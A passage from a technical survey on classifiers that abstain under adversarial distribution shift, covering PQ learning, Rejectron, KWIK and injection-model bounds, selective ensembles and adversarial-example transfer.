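The bound on false abstention rises as the error limit falls. With d = 10, a million training examples, a million test inputs and δ = 0.05, the bound is 4.2% for an error limit of 1% and 42% for a limit of 0.1%.

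### How large the guarantees are

For future inputs from Q, beyond those in the batch, Goldwasser and colleagues choose ε to balance the two rates. With probability at least 1 − δ, false abstention is at most ε\* and error is at most 2ε\*, where

ε\* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n.

The guarantee for the batch itself has smaller constants and applies to both rates equally. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bounds are as follows.

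| Training examples (and as many test inputs) | False abstention on future inputs | Error on future inputs | Each rate within the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29% | 57% | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4% | 6.8% | 2.0% |

An error bound of 57% is worthless because tossing a coin does better on average. The bounds become useful only with a lot of data or a very simple class. For a class flexible enough that d is one million, n must exceed roughly 157 million before ε\* drops below 100%.

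Up to logarithmic factors, the rates shrink as √(d/n), whereas the error of an ordinary learner facing no adversary shrinks as d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable. In their construction, the training distribution is uniform over 8n inputs, the test distribution is uniform over √(8dn) of those, and d of the test inputs are positive. With d = 2 and n = 10,000, there are 80,000 training inputs, and 400 of them can appear in testing, including two positives. The training sample usually misses most of the 400. If the learner refuses to label 200 unseen test inputs, it rejects 0.25% of the training distribution, and if it labels them all negative when one is positive, it mislabels 0.25% of the test distribution.

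More unlabelled test inputs do not help the learner here, because the test distribution never varies. In the game with the altered batch, a second construction shows that the training set and the batch must both grow as d/ε².

The upper and lower bounds shrink at nearly the same rate, but they are far apart. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the lower bound for the two rates combined is about 0.28%, while the upper bounds add up to 86%. Rejectron might do much better in practice than its guarantee.

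Noise does more harm. If the best hypothesis errs at rate η on both the training and the test distribution, no learner can guarantee that error and false abstention add up to less than √(η/8), however much data it has. In the construction for η = 2%, ten inputs each make up 1% of the training distribution, and one of them is really positive but always labelled negative in training. The test distribution contains the ten inputs in equal shares, correctly labelled. The learner cannot determine from the training data which input is mislabelled. It can abstain on all ten, which gives 10% false abstention, or label them all negative and be wrong 10% of the time.

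Rejectron can nearly match this limit if η is known and Λ is made smaller, but the constants in its bounds are large. Even with unlimited data, the bounds at η = 2% are 44% for error and 80% for false abstention. This is a serious restriction because many useful classifiers have error rates of 2% or more. Random noise that flips each label with a probability below one half is easier to handle. The learner can first correct the labels using extra training examples, though the number needed grows with n².

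### Refusing without labels, and a test on handwriting

**URejectron** is a variant of Rejectron that ignores the training labels. In each round it looks for two hypotheses that agree on all the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and refuses to classify those test inputs. It has the same bounds for the batch as Rejectron. Because it needs no labels, it can work alongside any classifier, including one with many classes.

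URejectron can also refuse inputs whose labels are certain. Suppose the threshold learner has negative training points at 0.10 and 0.20, and the adversary sends many copies of 0.15. Given the training labels, 0.15 must be negative. But thresholds of 0.12 and 0.18 agree with each other on all the training inputs and disagree at 0.15, so URejectron may refuse it. Each round also needs a more powerful ERM that searches over disagreements between pairs of hypotheses.

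Goldwasser and colleagues tested a much simplified version on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters (a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t) and kept back another 3,000 of each letter. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, mislabelled 3.6% of ordinary test letters, and a small neural network mislabelled 1.3%.

The researchers built two test sets of 48,000 images each, half of them ordinary letters held out from training. For the other half of the adversarial set, an attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies of it, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 brightness levels out of 256. The other half of the natural set was capital letters. The defence ran only one round, in which a second model learned to tell training images from test images, and the system refused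 to classify the images that looked most clearly like test images. At a suitable cutoff, the system refused few ordinary letters and made few errors on each test set.

SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to refuse but is trained without the test batch, served as a comparison. It refused 21% of ordinary letters, with an error rate of 0.02%, and 46% of the natural test set, with an error rate of 0.81%. On the adversarial set it refused only 24%, and its reported error rate was 77%. Half of that set was ordinary letters, so the 77% is too high to be the error rate for the whole set and probably refers mainly to the attacker's images.

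The experiment confirms that a rule fixed in advance cannot defend against repetition, and that even a crude check of the batch can detect it. It is weak evidence about other attacks because all 24,000 adversarial images were near-copies of eight originals, and the attacker did not try to fool the second model. The theorems also do not cover this one-round version, which replaces the search for rival hypotheses with an ordinary classifier.

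### A fixed price for each abstention

PQ learning limits errors and abstentions separately. Kalai and Kanade, in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, instead assign a fixed loss α to every abstention and a loss of 1 to every error, and minimize the average loss over the batch. Their learner takes a classifier h that fits the training data and chooses a probability of abstaining on each test input. It chooses these probabilities to minimize the worst-case loss over all hypotheses in the version space, any of which could be the true one.

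The learner can calculate this worst cost, because it depends only on the training data and the batch. If an adversary has altered a share γ of the batch, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average cost is at most

αγ + [2d · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)] / n.

The proof compares the learner with a hypothetical one that knows which inputs the adversary altered and abstains on exactly those. Abstaining adds αγ to the hypothetical learner's loss, and its worst-case loss on the remaining inputs is at most the ordinary error bound for the unaltered batch. The real learner minimizes the worst-case loss over all choices, so its worst-case loss is at most the sum of these two terms. The worst case is taken over the version space, which contains the true rule, so the real learner's actual loss is also at most this sum.

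With d = 10, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05, a penalty of 0.1 per abstention and a fifth of the batch altered, the bound is 4.9%. Ordinary learning error accounts for 2.9 percentage points of this, and it shrinks as d/n instead of √(d/n). Kalai and Kanade avoid the slower rate because they minimize the loss on the test inputs directly and do not separately limit abstentions on P. They show that their guarantee implies bounds similar to those of PQ learning, but that the reverse does not hold.

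Unlike PQ learning, this scoring also penalizes abstentions on adversarial inputs, which suits a system where people examine every abstention. But someone must decide in advance how much to penalize an abstention relative to an error.

The ellipsoid method, a standard optimization procedure, finds the probabilities with repeated calls to an ERM. Kalai and Kanade also extend the approach to linear regression, where the learner predicts a number. In that setting, the calculation takes polynomial time without access to an ERM.

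A learner that knew both distributions could use a simpler min-max rule, without any version space. Suppose the expected cost of trusting the classifier on an input is unknown, but averages at most η over the training distribution. In the worst case, all of that cost falls on the inputs that are most overrepresented in testing. The learner can limit the damage by choosing a number k and answering input x with probability

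min(1, k · P(x)/Q(x)).

The rule always answers inputs that are at most k times as common in testing as in training, and answers others less often. Its expected loss is at most α·D_k + kη, where D_k is the sum of max(Q(x) − k·P(x), 0) over all inputs, and P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of x in training and testing. With the best k, no other rule has a lower worst-case expected loss.

In the mushroom example with α = 0.2 and η = 0.1%, the bound is 18.3% when k = 1, because the learner refuses many familiar mushrooms just for being common in the test batch. When k = 10, the learner answers on all nine familiar species and refuses the new one, and the bound falls to 3%.

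In practice, the learner cannot estimate the two distributions well enough to apply this rule. Goldwasser and colleagues note that even telling whether two distributions are identical or don't overlap at all can require a number of samples that grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. Kalai and Kanade obtain a bound of the same form for k of at least 1, with the ordinary learning bound in place of η. They don't need to know P and Q because they consider only a hypothesis class of small VC dimension.

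### How much computation batch guarantees need

All the classification algorithms so far rely on an ERM to find the hypothesis with the fewest errors, which is computationally hard even for some very simple classes. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether PQ learning needs an ERM. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, proved that PQ learning is exactly as hard as learning with one-sided noise, in which the learner must avoid nearly all false positives and then miss as few positives as possible.

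The Slice-and-Dice algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier and splits the inputs by whether the classifier labels them positive or negative. Within each group, it looks for hypotheses that select test inputs but almost no training inputs, and abstains on the inputs they select.

The split is necessary. Suppose the hypotheses are lines through the origin, the training inputs are two opposite points u and −u, and the batch also contains another opposite pair, v and −v. The labels of v and −v are undetermined, so the learner should refuse them. But every line through the origin that does not touch these points puts v and −v on different sides, so no line separates that pair from the training inputs. After the split, each part contains one point from each pair, and a line can separate those two points.

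One-sided learning is probably easier than finding the fewest errors under arbitrary noise. For example, efficient PQ learners exist for parity functions, which check whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd, though nobody knew an efficient way to learn these functions from noisy data when Kalai and Kanade wrote. But an efficient PQ learner for rules of the form "A and B and C" would give an efficient way to learn any "or" of such rules. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) still lists learning these "ors" efficiently as a long-standing open problem.

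**Testable learning under distribution shift** (TDS learning) looks easier than judging each input. The learner either refuses the entire batch or returns a classifier with error at most ε on the test distribution. It must accept, with high probability, when the training and test distributions are the same. Researchers have found efficient algorithms for linear classifiers that do not need ERM, as long as the training distribution has a convenient shape such as a Gaussian. However, an adversary who controls part of the batch may be able to make the learner refuse all of it, including the ordinary inputs.

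*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) proves that anyone with a PQ learner can build a TDS learner. A PQ learner refuses few inputs from the training distribution, so a high refusal rate in the batch is a sign that the distributions differ. Conversely, Klivans and colleagues proved that one can turn a TDS learner into a PQ learner with only a polynomial increase in computation, if the TDS learner works for every training distribution.

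Klivans and colleagues run the TDS learner on the two distributions. If it accepts, its classifier already has low error and doesn't need to refuse any inputs. If it tends to reject, it has detected a difference using m test inputs. They then imagine replacing m inputs from P, one at a time, with inputs from Q. The probability of acceptance falls noticeably over the m replacements, so at least one replacement must account for about 1/m of the fall. Holding the other inputs fixed at that step gives a test of a single input that distinguishes Q from P slightly better than chance.

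Many such weak tests together sort inputs into regions. The learner abstains in regions that contain almost only test inputs. It can assign any label in regions where almost all inputs come from the training distribution, because few test inputs land there. In the remaining regions, the TDS learner accepts and its classifier supplies the labels. Standard methods for combining weak tests fail here because they keep changing the training and test distributions, and the TDS learner's acceptance of a changed pair may reveal nothing about the original pair. Sorting inputs into separate regions avoids this problem because a classifier that works within a region can stay in use there.

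The equivalence also means that TDS learning has the same computational obstacles as PQ learning. For linear classifiers, these obstacles remain even when every input lies well away from the true boundary. Efficient methods must therefore make assumptions about the training distribution or obtain more information than random labelled examples provide.

Klivans and colleagues give one such method for linear classifiers. The learner requests labels for inputs of its choice and uses them to estimate the direction of the true boundary closely. It answers only on inputs far enough from the estimated boundary that the remaining uncertainty cannot change the label. It then rescales the inputs it has not yet covered, so that a fair share of them lie far from the boundary, and repeats the process until it abstains on only a fraction ε of the training distribution. The learner fixes its rule before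 seeing any test input, but an adversary cannot exploit this by repeating inputs, because every answer is correct when the estimates are accurate enough.

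## Proofs for inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems cannot wait for the batch of test inputs that Rejectron needs, but they often learn the correct label soon after they answer and can then train on it. Goel and colleagues point out that this lets an adversary do harm twice with the same input. The input may fool the learner when it arrives, and training on it may distort later answers.

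### Learners that know what they know

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined KWIK learning as a game between a learner and an opponent. The opponent picks the true rule from a hypothesis class that the learner knows, then sends any inputs it likes, one at a time. The rule may return a number, such as the probability that a picture shows a cat. For each input, the learner either answers or abstains. A single answer that is wrong by more than a tolerance ε loses the game. After an abstention, the learner sees the correct output or a noisy observation of it. The learner must avoid losing with probability at least 1 − δ, and its number of abstentions must stay below a fixed limit however long the game goes on.

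Li and colleagues were interested in exploration rather than security. A route planner that guesses the cost of untried roads may keep taking a familiar route and never find a cheaper one. If the planner can tell which costs its data determine, it can choose to try the roads whose costs are still undetermined.

A KWIK learner keeps the hypotheses that have done well so far and abstains when two of them differ by more than ε on the new input. If the class H is finite and the labels have no noise, each abstention rules out at least one hypothesis, so there are at most |H| − 1 abstentions. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 patrons, there are 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner abstains at most 379 times, although more than a million groups could turn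 up. Noisy labels require more abstentions. To learn a coin's probability of heads to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, their method abstains 738 times.

The limit of |H| − 1 abstentions is too high to be useful for large classes. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions* that it can be the best possible even for intervals. Suppose the hypotheses are the intervals from 0 to a, where a is any whole number up to 999,999. The opponent sends 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every label is positive. Each label rules out only one interval, so the learner abstains 999,999 times. If a can be any real number, the number of abstentions has no limit.

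Allowing one mistake reduces the 999,999 abstentions to about 1,400, and allowing two reduces them to at most 300. With one mistake allowed, a simple version of the method answers with the majority of surviving hypotheses if fewer than 1,000 disagree with that majority, and abstains otherwise. A mistake then leaves fewer than 1,000 hypotheses, and each abstention before it removes at least 1,000, so the method abstains at most about 2,000 times. Adjusting the cutoff along the way reduces this to about 1,400. Sayedi and colleagues compare the problem to finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, when only a few eggs may break.

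### Ambiguity as a safety problem

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues considered KWIK learning as a possible safety tool in MIRI's 2016 research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. One of the agenda's eight topics was inductive ambiguity identification, which aims for a system that notices undetermined labels by itself and asks a person only when necessary. They retell a parable about an army classifier meant to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network learned to judge brightness. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tank type and another about brightness would abstain on an American tank in sunshine. A person's label would then show which hypothesis was wrong.

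Taylor and colleagues wanted a guarantee that a system would eventually make no significant mistakes. A guarantee of 95% accuracy was not enough, because a single mistake could be catastrophic. They also wanted the guarantee to hold without assuming that later inputs would resemble the training data, since an enemy who heard about the tank classifier might start disguising tanks. KWIK learning meets both requirements, but efficient algorithms existed only for simple hypothesis classes, such as small finite ones.

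In a MIRI talk the same year, Jessica Taylor objected that the true model of the world is unlikely to be in the hypothesis class, because the hypotheses have to fit inside the learner. A 2011 extension of KWIK learning handles some cases where the true model is missing from the class, but Taylor and colleagues note that the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear hypotheses.

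Taylor's own proposal was to assume only a "grain of truth". The learner has a prior Q, which assigns a probability to every possible labelling rule f. The right prior, P, is unknown, but for some number k,

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every f.

With k = 100, a rule with probability 10% under P must have probability at least 0.1% under Q. Any sequence of labels is therefore at least a hundredth as probable under Q as under P. This limits how often the learner can be badly surprised, but doesn't rule out one very bad surprise. The assumption also fails if Q gives zero probability to a rule that is possible under P, so it weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it. Taylor said initial results suggested a learner could avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some cases, but the work was unfinished.

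### Ordinary inputs mixed with adversarial ones

KWIK learning counts every abstention, including those the adversary forces. The **injection model**, which Goel and colleagues proposed in 2023, counts mistakes on all inputs but abstentions only on inputs the adversary did not inject. The adversary first fixes a distribution of ordinary inputs and a true rule from the hypothesis class. In each of T rounds, it either lets through a random ordinary input or injects an input of its choice, and it must decide which before seeing the ordinary one. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct label. It never finds out which inputs were injected, so it cannot calculate its own score. Unlike in PQ learning, it has no clean training set to start from.

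Blanchard and colleagues give an example from computer hardware where this scoring makes sense. A processor can guess which way a program will branch and start work early, or it can wait. It learns the correct branch either way. A wrong guess wastes work on any program, but waiting is a loss only on the ordinary programs that guessing is supposed to speed up.

For thresholds, the consistent selective strategy makes no mistakes in this model, and Goel and colleagues bound its expected false abstentions by 2 ln T, or about 28 in a million rounds. After n ordinary inputs, the newest one can lie in the gap only if it is the closest so far to the true threshold on its side. At most two of the n inputs are the closest on their side, and the newest is equally likely to be any of the n, so the probability that it lies in the gap is at most 2/n. Summing 2/n over the rounds gives the logarithm. Injected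 inputs carry correct labels, so they can only narrow the gap.

The strategy still fails for intervals. The **star number** of a class determines whether a learner that never errs can keep false abstentions rare for every distribution. It is the largest s for which there are s inputs and a hypothesis h such that, for each input, some other hypothesis differs from h on that input but on none of the other s − 1. The star number is 2 for thresholds and infinite for intervals. False abstentions need not exceed about s · ln T when s is finite, but they can grow in proportion to T when it is infinite.

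A learner that accepts one mistake can handle intervals easily. It answers "negative" between two negative examples until it is wrong. The mistake reveals a point inside the interval, and each end then behaves like a threshold.

### Measuring the disagreement that remains

To extend this idea to other classes, Goel and colleagues needed a measure of progress that improves with every mistake. A set of hypotheses **shatters** a group of inputs if it can label them in every possible way. The **shattering probability** ρₖ(V) is the chance that the version space V shatters k inputs drawn at random from the ordinary distribution. When k = 1, this is the probability that an input from that distribution falls in the disagreement region.

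Some progress is visible only in larger groups of inputs. After 1,000 negative examples of an unknown interval, practically every new input is still undetermined, so ρ₁ is 1. But an interval in the version space can contain two new inputs only if they fall in the same gap between examples, so ρ₂ is about 0.2%.

When an input x arrives, the learner splits V into V₀, the hypotheses that label x negative, and V₁, those that label it positive, and computes the shattering probability ρₖ of each. If both values are at least 60% of ρₖ(V), it abstains. Otherwise it answers with the label whose subset has the larger value. If the answer is wrong, the correct hypotheses are in the other subset, so the mistake reduces the shattering probability to less than 60% of its previous value.

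Ordinary inputs rarely cause an abstention, because of the inequality

ρₖ(V₀) + ρₖ(V₁) ≤ ρₖ(V) + Pr[V shatters x together with k ordinary inputs].

The left side counts a group twice only if both halves shatter it, which means V can label the group and x together in every possible way. When the learner abstains, the left side is at least 1.2 times ρₖ(V), so the last term must be at least 0.2 times ρₖ(V). For an ordinary x, that term averages ρₖ₊₁(V), so by Markov's inequality the chance of a false abstention is at most 5 · ρₖ₊₁(V)/ρₖ(V).

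The learner starts with k equal to the VC dimension d. No group of d + 1 inputs can be shattered, so the learner almost never abstains on ordinary inputs at this stage. Once ρₖ drops to T^(−k), the learner moves down to groups of k − 1. In total, it makes about d² · ln T mistakes and at most 6d false abstentions in expectation, however many inputs the adversary injects.

The learner has to know the distribution of ordinary inputs to calculate these probabilities. Goel and colleagues explain why it cannot take the simpler approach of using that knowledge to replace the class with a finite list of hypotheses that covers it closely. At least one hypothesis on the list would be accurate on ordinary inputs, but an adversary could inject inputs on which the true rule differs from every hypothesis on the list.

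### A single potential for groups of every size

The factor d² arises because the learner starts a new count of mistakes each time it moves to smaller groups. Goel and colleagues conjectured that the right factor was d, and Blanchard and colleagues proved an upper bound of this form in November 2026. They combine the shattering probabilities for all group sizes into one weighted potential,

Θ(V) = 1 + β·ρ₁(V) + β²·ρ₂(V) + … + β^d·ρ_d(V),

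where β is a number the user chooses. The learner abstains if Θ(V₀) and Θ(V₁) are both above three quarters of Θ(V), and otherwise answers with the label whose half has the larger potential.

Take d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, and set β equal to T. The potential starts at no more than (1 + β)^10, since no probability exceeds 1. It never falls below 1, because the true rule always stays in the version space. Each mistake multiplies it by at most 3/4, so the number of mistakes is at most

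10 · ln(1,000,001) / ln(4/3) ≈ 480.

The learner abstains only when both halves are above three quarters of Θ(V), so their sum exceeds Θ(V) by more than half of Θ(V). On an ordinary input, the average excess is at most Θ(V)/β, because the excess for groups of size k averages ρₖ₊₁, which has β times as much weight in the potential as ρₖ. The chance of a false abstention is therefore at most 2/β per round, or at most two expected over a million rounds. The 2023 method's bounds for the same case are roughly 1,400 mistakes and 60 false abstentions.

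Changing β to 10,000 lowers the limit on mistakes to 320 but raises the limit on expected false abstentions to 200.

This learner abstains much less often than one that does so whenever consistent hypotheses disagree. Suppose ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, β is 1,000, and the threshold is known to lie between 0.20 and 0.35. The potential is 1 + 1,000 × 0.15 = 151. For the input 0.28, a positive label would leave a potential of 81 and a negative one 71. Both are below three quarters of 151, so the learner answers "positive", although the label is undetermined. It would start abstaining only when the interval of possible thresholds was narrower than 0.001.

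The older rule is therefore better for thresholds when no mistake is acceptable. The new one is useful for classes with an infinite star number, such as intervals. Even for these classes, the adversary can choose which inputs the learner gets wrong, and the bound counts all mistakes equally, whether trivial or disastrous.

### Noisy labels

All these methods discard a hypothesis as soon as one label contradicts it, so a single wrong label can eliminate the correct hypothesis. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrected some of the 2023 proofs and gave the first analysis of the injection model with noise. The analysis covers thresholds with a known distribution, where random noise flips each label with the same probability η < 1/2.

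Her learner abstains in the disagreement region and divides it into three parts that are equally probable under the ordinary distribution. After M inputs land in the middle part, the learner discards the thresholds that make many more errors on those inputs than the best threshold does. Wherever the true threshold is, at least one of the outer parts contains only thresholds that disagree with it on half or more of the M inputs. With high probability, each update therefore removes about a third of the region. The adversary cannot prevent this by its choice of inputs, because the learner counts only those in the middle part.

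Heinzler proves that the learner makes at most one more mistake, in expectation, than the true rule makes on the noisy labels. Her bound on false abstentions grows as (ln T)², with large constants. With 10% noise and a million rounds, M is about 345 and the bound is about 28,000, compared with 28 when there is no noise. Extending the method to shattering probabilities, and so to other classes, remained an open problem in her thesis.

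### When the learner does not know the distribution

In practice, a learner rarely knows the exact distribution of its ordinary inputs. It could try to estimate shattering probabilities from past inputs, but an adversary can distort the estimate. To estimate ρ₁, the learner might set aside each past example in turn and check whether the others leave its label undetermined. Blanchard and colleagues consider an adversary who sends many copies of an input whose label is already known. When the learner sets aside one copy, the others still determine its label, so the estimate falls toward zero even though the true disagreement region has not shrunk.

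In February 2026, Edelman and Goel proved that even when the hypothesis class has VC dimension 1, an adversary can force mistakes and expected false abstentions that add up to order √T. The inputs in their proof are the nodes of a tree, and each hypothesis labels the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf positive and all other nodes negative.

With a million rounds, the adversary uses about 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. The inputs in each block are drawn at random from 1,000 children of the current node on the true path, only one of which is positive. The next block draws from the positive child's own children, so earlier labels don't help. One block, chosen at random, consists of ordinary inputs, and the adversary injects all the others. The learner can't tell which block is the ordinary one, so each abstention adds 1/1,000 to its expected loss. Answering "negative" before the positive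 child has appeared also has about a 1/1,000 chance of being wrong. Whatever the learner does, its losses over a million rounds are of order 1,000. If it knew the distribution, it could limit itself to 48 mistakes and two expected false abstentions.

Edelman and Goel also gave a learner for this setting. It keeps a score for each small group of past examples, which measures how uncertain their labels would be if the learner discarded them. It answers only if a mistake would lower the total score by at least a set amount. An adversary may have to inject many inputs to make this learner refuse one ordinary input, and that refusal adds little to the total error. For straight lines in the plane, the total error grows roughly as T^(2/3).

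The same month, *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee that covers every class of finite VC dimension. The method considers many possible collections of past inputs, one of which contains only ordinary inputs, and builds a learner from each. It then combines the learners so that the result is not much worse than the learner built from only ordinary inputs. Blanchard and colleagues improved the rates in November. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

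| Work | Hypothesis classes | Growth of mistakes plus false abstentions | Holds if the adversary adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | VC dimension 1 | √T | yes |
| Edelman and Goel | straight lines in the plane | T^(2/3) | yes |
| Yu and Blanchard | any with finite VC dimension d | d² · T^(3/4) | only for some classes |
| Blanchard and colleagues | any with finite VC dimension d | √(dT) | only for some classes, with larger factors |

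For d = 10 and a million rounds, d² · T^(3/4) is over three million, more than the number of rounds, while √(dT) is about 3,200. A user can also accept more false abstentions in exchange for fewer mistakes. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, Blanchard and colleagues achieve mistakes of order T^α and false abstentions of order d · T^(1−α), and they prove that no learner can improve on this tradeoff by more than a constant factor.

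The learner tracks a total rather than estimating probabilities. For every group of k past examples whose labels could change in any combination while all other labels stayed the same, it adds β^k to the total. Because this is a total and not an average, an adversary cannot dilute it by adding copies of examples. Each new example multiplies the total by at most 1 + β, and each mistake multiplies it by at most 3/4. The total starts at 1 and never falls below 1, so its earlier growth limits the number of mistakes.

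False abstentions are rare because, in any history, only about 2d/β examples would have made the learner abstain if they had come last. The ordinary inputs arrive in random order, so the i-th of them is such an example with probability at most about 2d/(βi). A refined version gives older examples more weight, which removes a factor of ln T from the bound on false abstentions but roughly doubles the bound on mistakes.

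The constants are still large. With d = 10, a million rounds and β chosen to balance the two kinds of error, the refined version may make up to about 21,500 mistakes, compared with 480 when the distribution is known. The lower bound is √(dT)/1024, or about three mistakes. The two bounds grow at the same rate, but they are too far apart to show how many mistakes the best learner would make in this case.

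### Adversaries who adapt and labels that stay hidden

The argument about random order assumes an **oblivious adversary**, who plans every injection in advance. It fails against an adaptive adversary, who chooses each injection after seeing the earlier inputs and answers, because reshuffling the ordinary inputs would then change the injected ones too. The proof for a learner that knows the distribution does not use this argument, and its limits of 480 mistakes and two false abstentions also hold against adaptive adversaries.

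When the distribution is unknown, Blanchard and colleagues return to Yu and Blanchard's method of combining learners. It works for classes with a finite **reduction dimension**, which means that a limited number of labelled examples can produce only a modest variety of version spaces on any given set of inputs. For linear classifiers in p dimensions, which meet this condition, mistakes over T rounds are of order T^α + p⁵(ln T)⁵ and false abstentions are of order p⁵ · T^(1−α) · (ln T)⁵. For p = 2 and a million rounds, p⁵(ln T)⁵ is already about 16 million, which is more than the number of rounds, so the bounds are useful only over much longer periods. Nobody has shown whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against an adaptive adversary.

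A learner may also never see the correct label after it abstains, for instance when a filter blocks a message and nobody checks it. This does not affect the weighted potential with a known distribution, because the learner updates its version space only after mistakes, when it always sees the label. If the distribution is unknown, the labels the learner sees come only from inputs it chose to answer, so they are no longer a fair sample. Blanchard and colleagues solve this by storing every input without its label, using labels only after mistakes, and resetting the version space at regular intervals. Against an oblivious adversary, the change adds a term of order d(ln T)³ to the false abstentions and otherwise worsens the guarantees by only a constant factor. The team used the AI models GPT-5.6 Pro and GPT-6 Astra to improve parts of this proof and the one for adaptive adversaries.

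Computing a weighted potential typically takes time exponential in d. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether an efficient learner exists, perhaps one that uses an ERM, as Rejectron does.

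## Experiments with several trained networks

Nobody can list every neural network that fits a training set, so practical versions of the method use a small sample of them, called an ensemble. The simplest way to build an ensemble is to train the same architecture several times on the same data. Each run starts from different random weights and ends with a slightly different network. The learner answers if the networks agree on a label and abstains otherwise.

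Using several trained networks to decide when to abstain helps on ordinary inputs. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compared four ways of deciding which photographs a network should refuse, using a collection with 100 categories. An ensemble of five networks was best at separating right answers from wrong ones. In further tests, abstention became less reliable as inputs moved away from the training data, for example when tissue images came from a different hospital, and an adversary can move inputs much further than that.

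### What a small sample misses

The networks in a sample can all agree on a wrong label, because the sample may not contain the true rule or anything close to it. Suppose 5% of the networks that training could produce would give an input a different label. The probability that ten networks drawn at random include none of these is 0.95^10, or about 60%. It takes 59 networks to bring that probability below 5%.

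Adding networks does not help if training hardly ever produces one that disagrees with the others. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) tested this with bird pictures in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Every waterbird in their training set appeared over water and every landbird over land, so a network could fit the data using only the background. They trained two networks independently and used a few extra labelled pictures to pick the better one. It was 36.0% accurate on the hardest group of test pictures, compared with 34.8% for the two networks combined. Apparently neither network had learned to use the bird itself. If so, both would give the same wrong label to a waterbird on land, and the learner would not abstain.

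### Selective ensembles

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, used a statistical test to decide whether the networks in an ensemble agree enough to give an answer. Each network votes for a label, and the test computes the probability that fair coin flips would split the votes for the top two labels at least as unevenly. If this probability is at most α, which they set to 5%, the ensemble returns the leading label. Otherwise it abstains.

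With five networks, even a unanimous vote has a probability of 2 · (1/2)^5, or 6.25%, which is too high to pass, so the ensemble abstains on every input. With ten networks, a vote of 9 to 1 passes at 2.1%, but a vote of 8 to 2 fails at 10.9%. With twenty networks, a vote of 15 to 5 is enough to pass.

Black and colleagues define the mode as the label that the training procedure produces most often for an input. Their guarantee is that, for any input, with probability at least 1 − α over the random choice of networks, the ensemble either abstains or returns the mode. So if ensembles abstain on at most a share β of ordinary inputs, two separately built ensembles differ on at most 2(α + β) of them on average, counting cases where only one abstains. With α = 5% and β = 3%, the limit is 16%.

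In the experiments, no two ensembles of ten or more networks gave different labels to the same test input. The table shows results for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The last column is calculated from the reported accuracy and abstention rates.

| Dataset | Inputs on which some single networks differed | Abstention with 10 networks | Abstention with 20 networks | Wrong answers among those given, 10 networks |
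|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 57.0% | 29.1% | 16.5% | 18.8% |
| Adult income | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| Seizure | 6.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Warfarin dosing | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 30.5% |
| Taiwanese credit | 8.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 16.8% |
| Clothing images | 6.1% | 5.9% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| Colon tissue images | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 5.6% |

The abstention rates are low, but consistent answers can still be wrong. On the warfarin data, the ensembles answered for 95% of patients, and almost a third of those answers were wrong. Black and colleagues note that the most common prediction may not be the true label.

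The guarantee therefore gives no protection against an attacker who finds an input to which most networks assign the same wrong label. The ensemble will probably return that label, and adding networks makes this more likely. Larger ensembles can also return a label when more members disagree. An ensemble of twenty networks can do so even if five disagree, whereas the consistent selective strategy would abstain if a single consistent hypothesis disagreed.

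### Adversarial examples that fool several networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, which is called transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes transfer to patterns in the data that predict labels well but that small changes to the input can reverse. Separately trained networks tend to learn similar patterns, so an attack that exploits them works on many networks.

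Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, used 1,000 photographs to measure how often attacks built on one network also fool others. They built the attacks on a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and changed no pixel value by more than 16 out of 255. A basic iterative attack fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time but fooled ViT, a vision transformer, only 7.5% of the time. A stronger attack called GRA fooled ViT 46.3% of the time and three other convolutional networks 82% to 85% of the time. A low transfer rate may therefore mean only that the attack was weak.

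These rates count any wrong label as a success, but an attacker gets past an ensemble that abstains on disagreement only if every member gives the same wrong label. That is harder when there are many labels, and *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) notes that attacked networks often give different wrong labels. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), untargeted examples transfer much better than targeted ones. Another survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), cites a large study in which targeted examples did not transfer between network designs.

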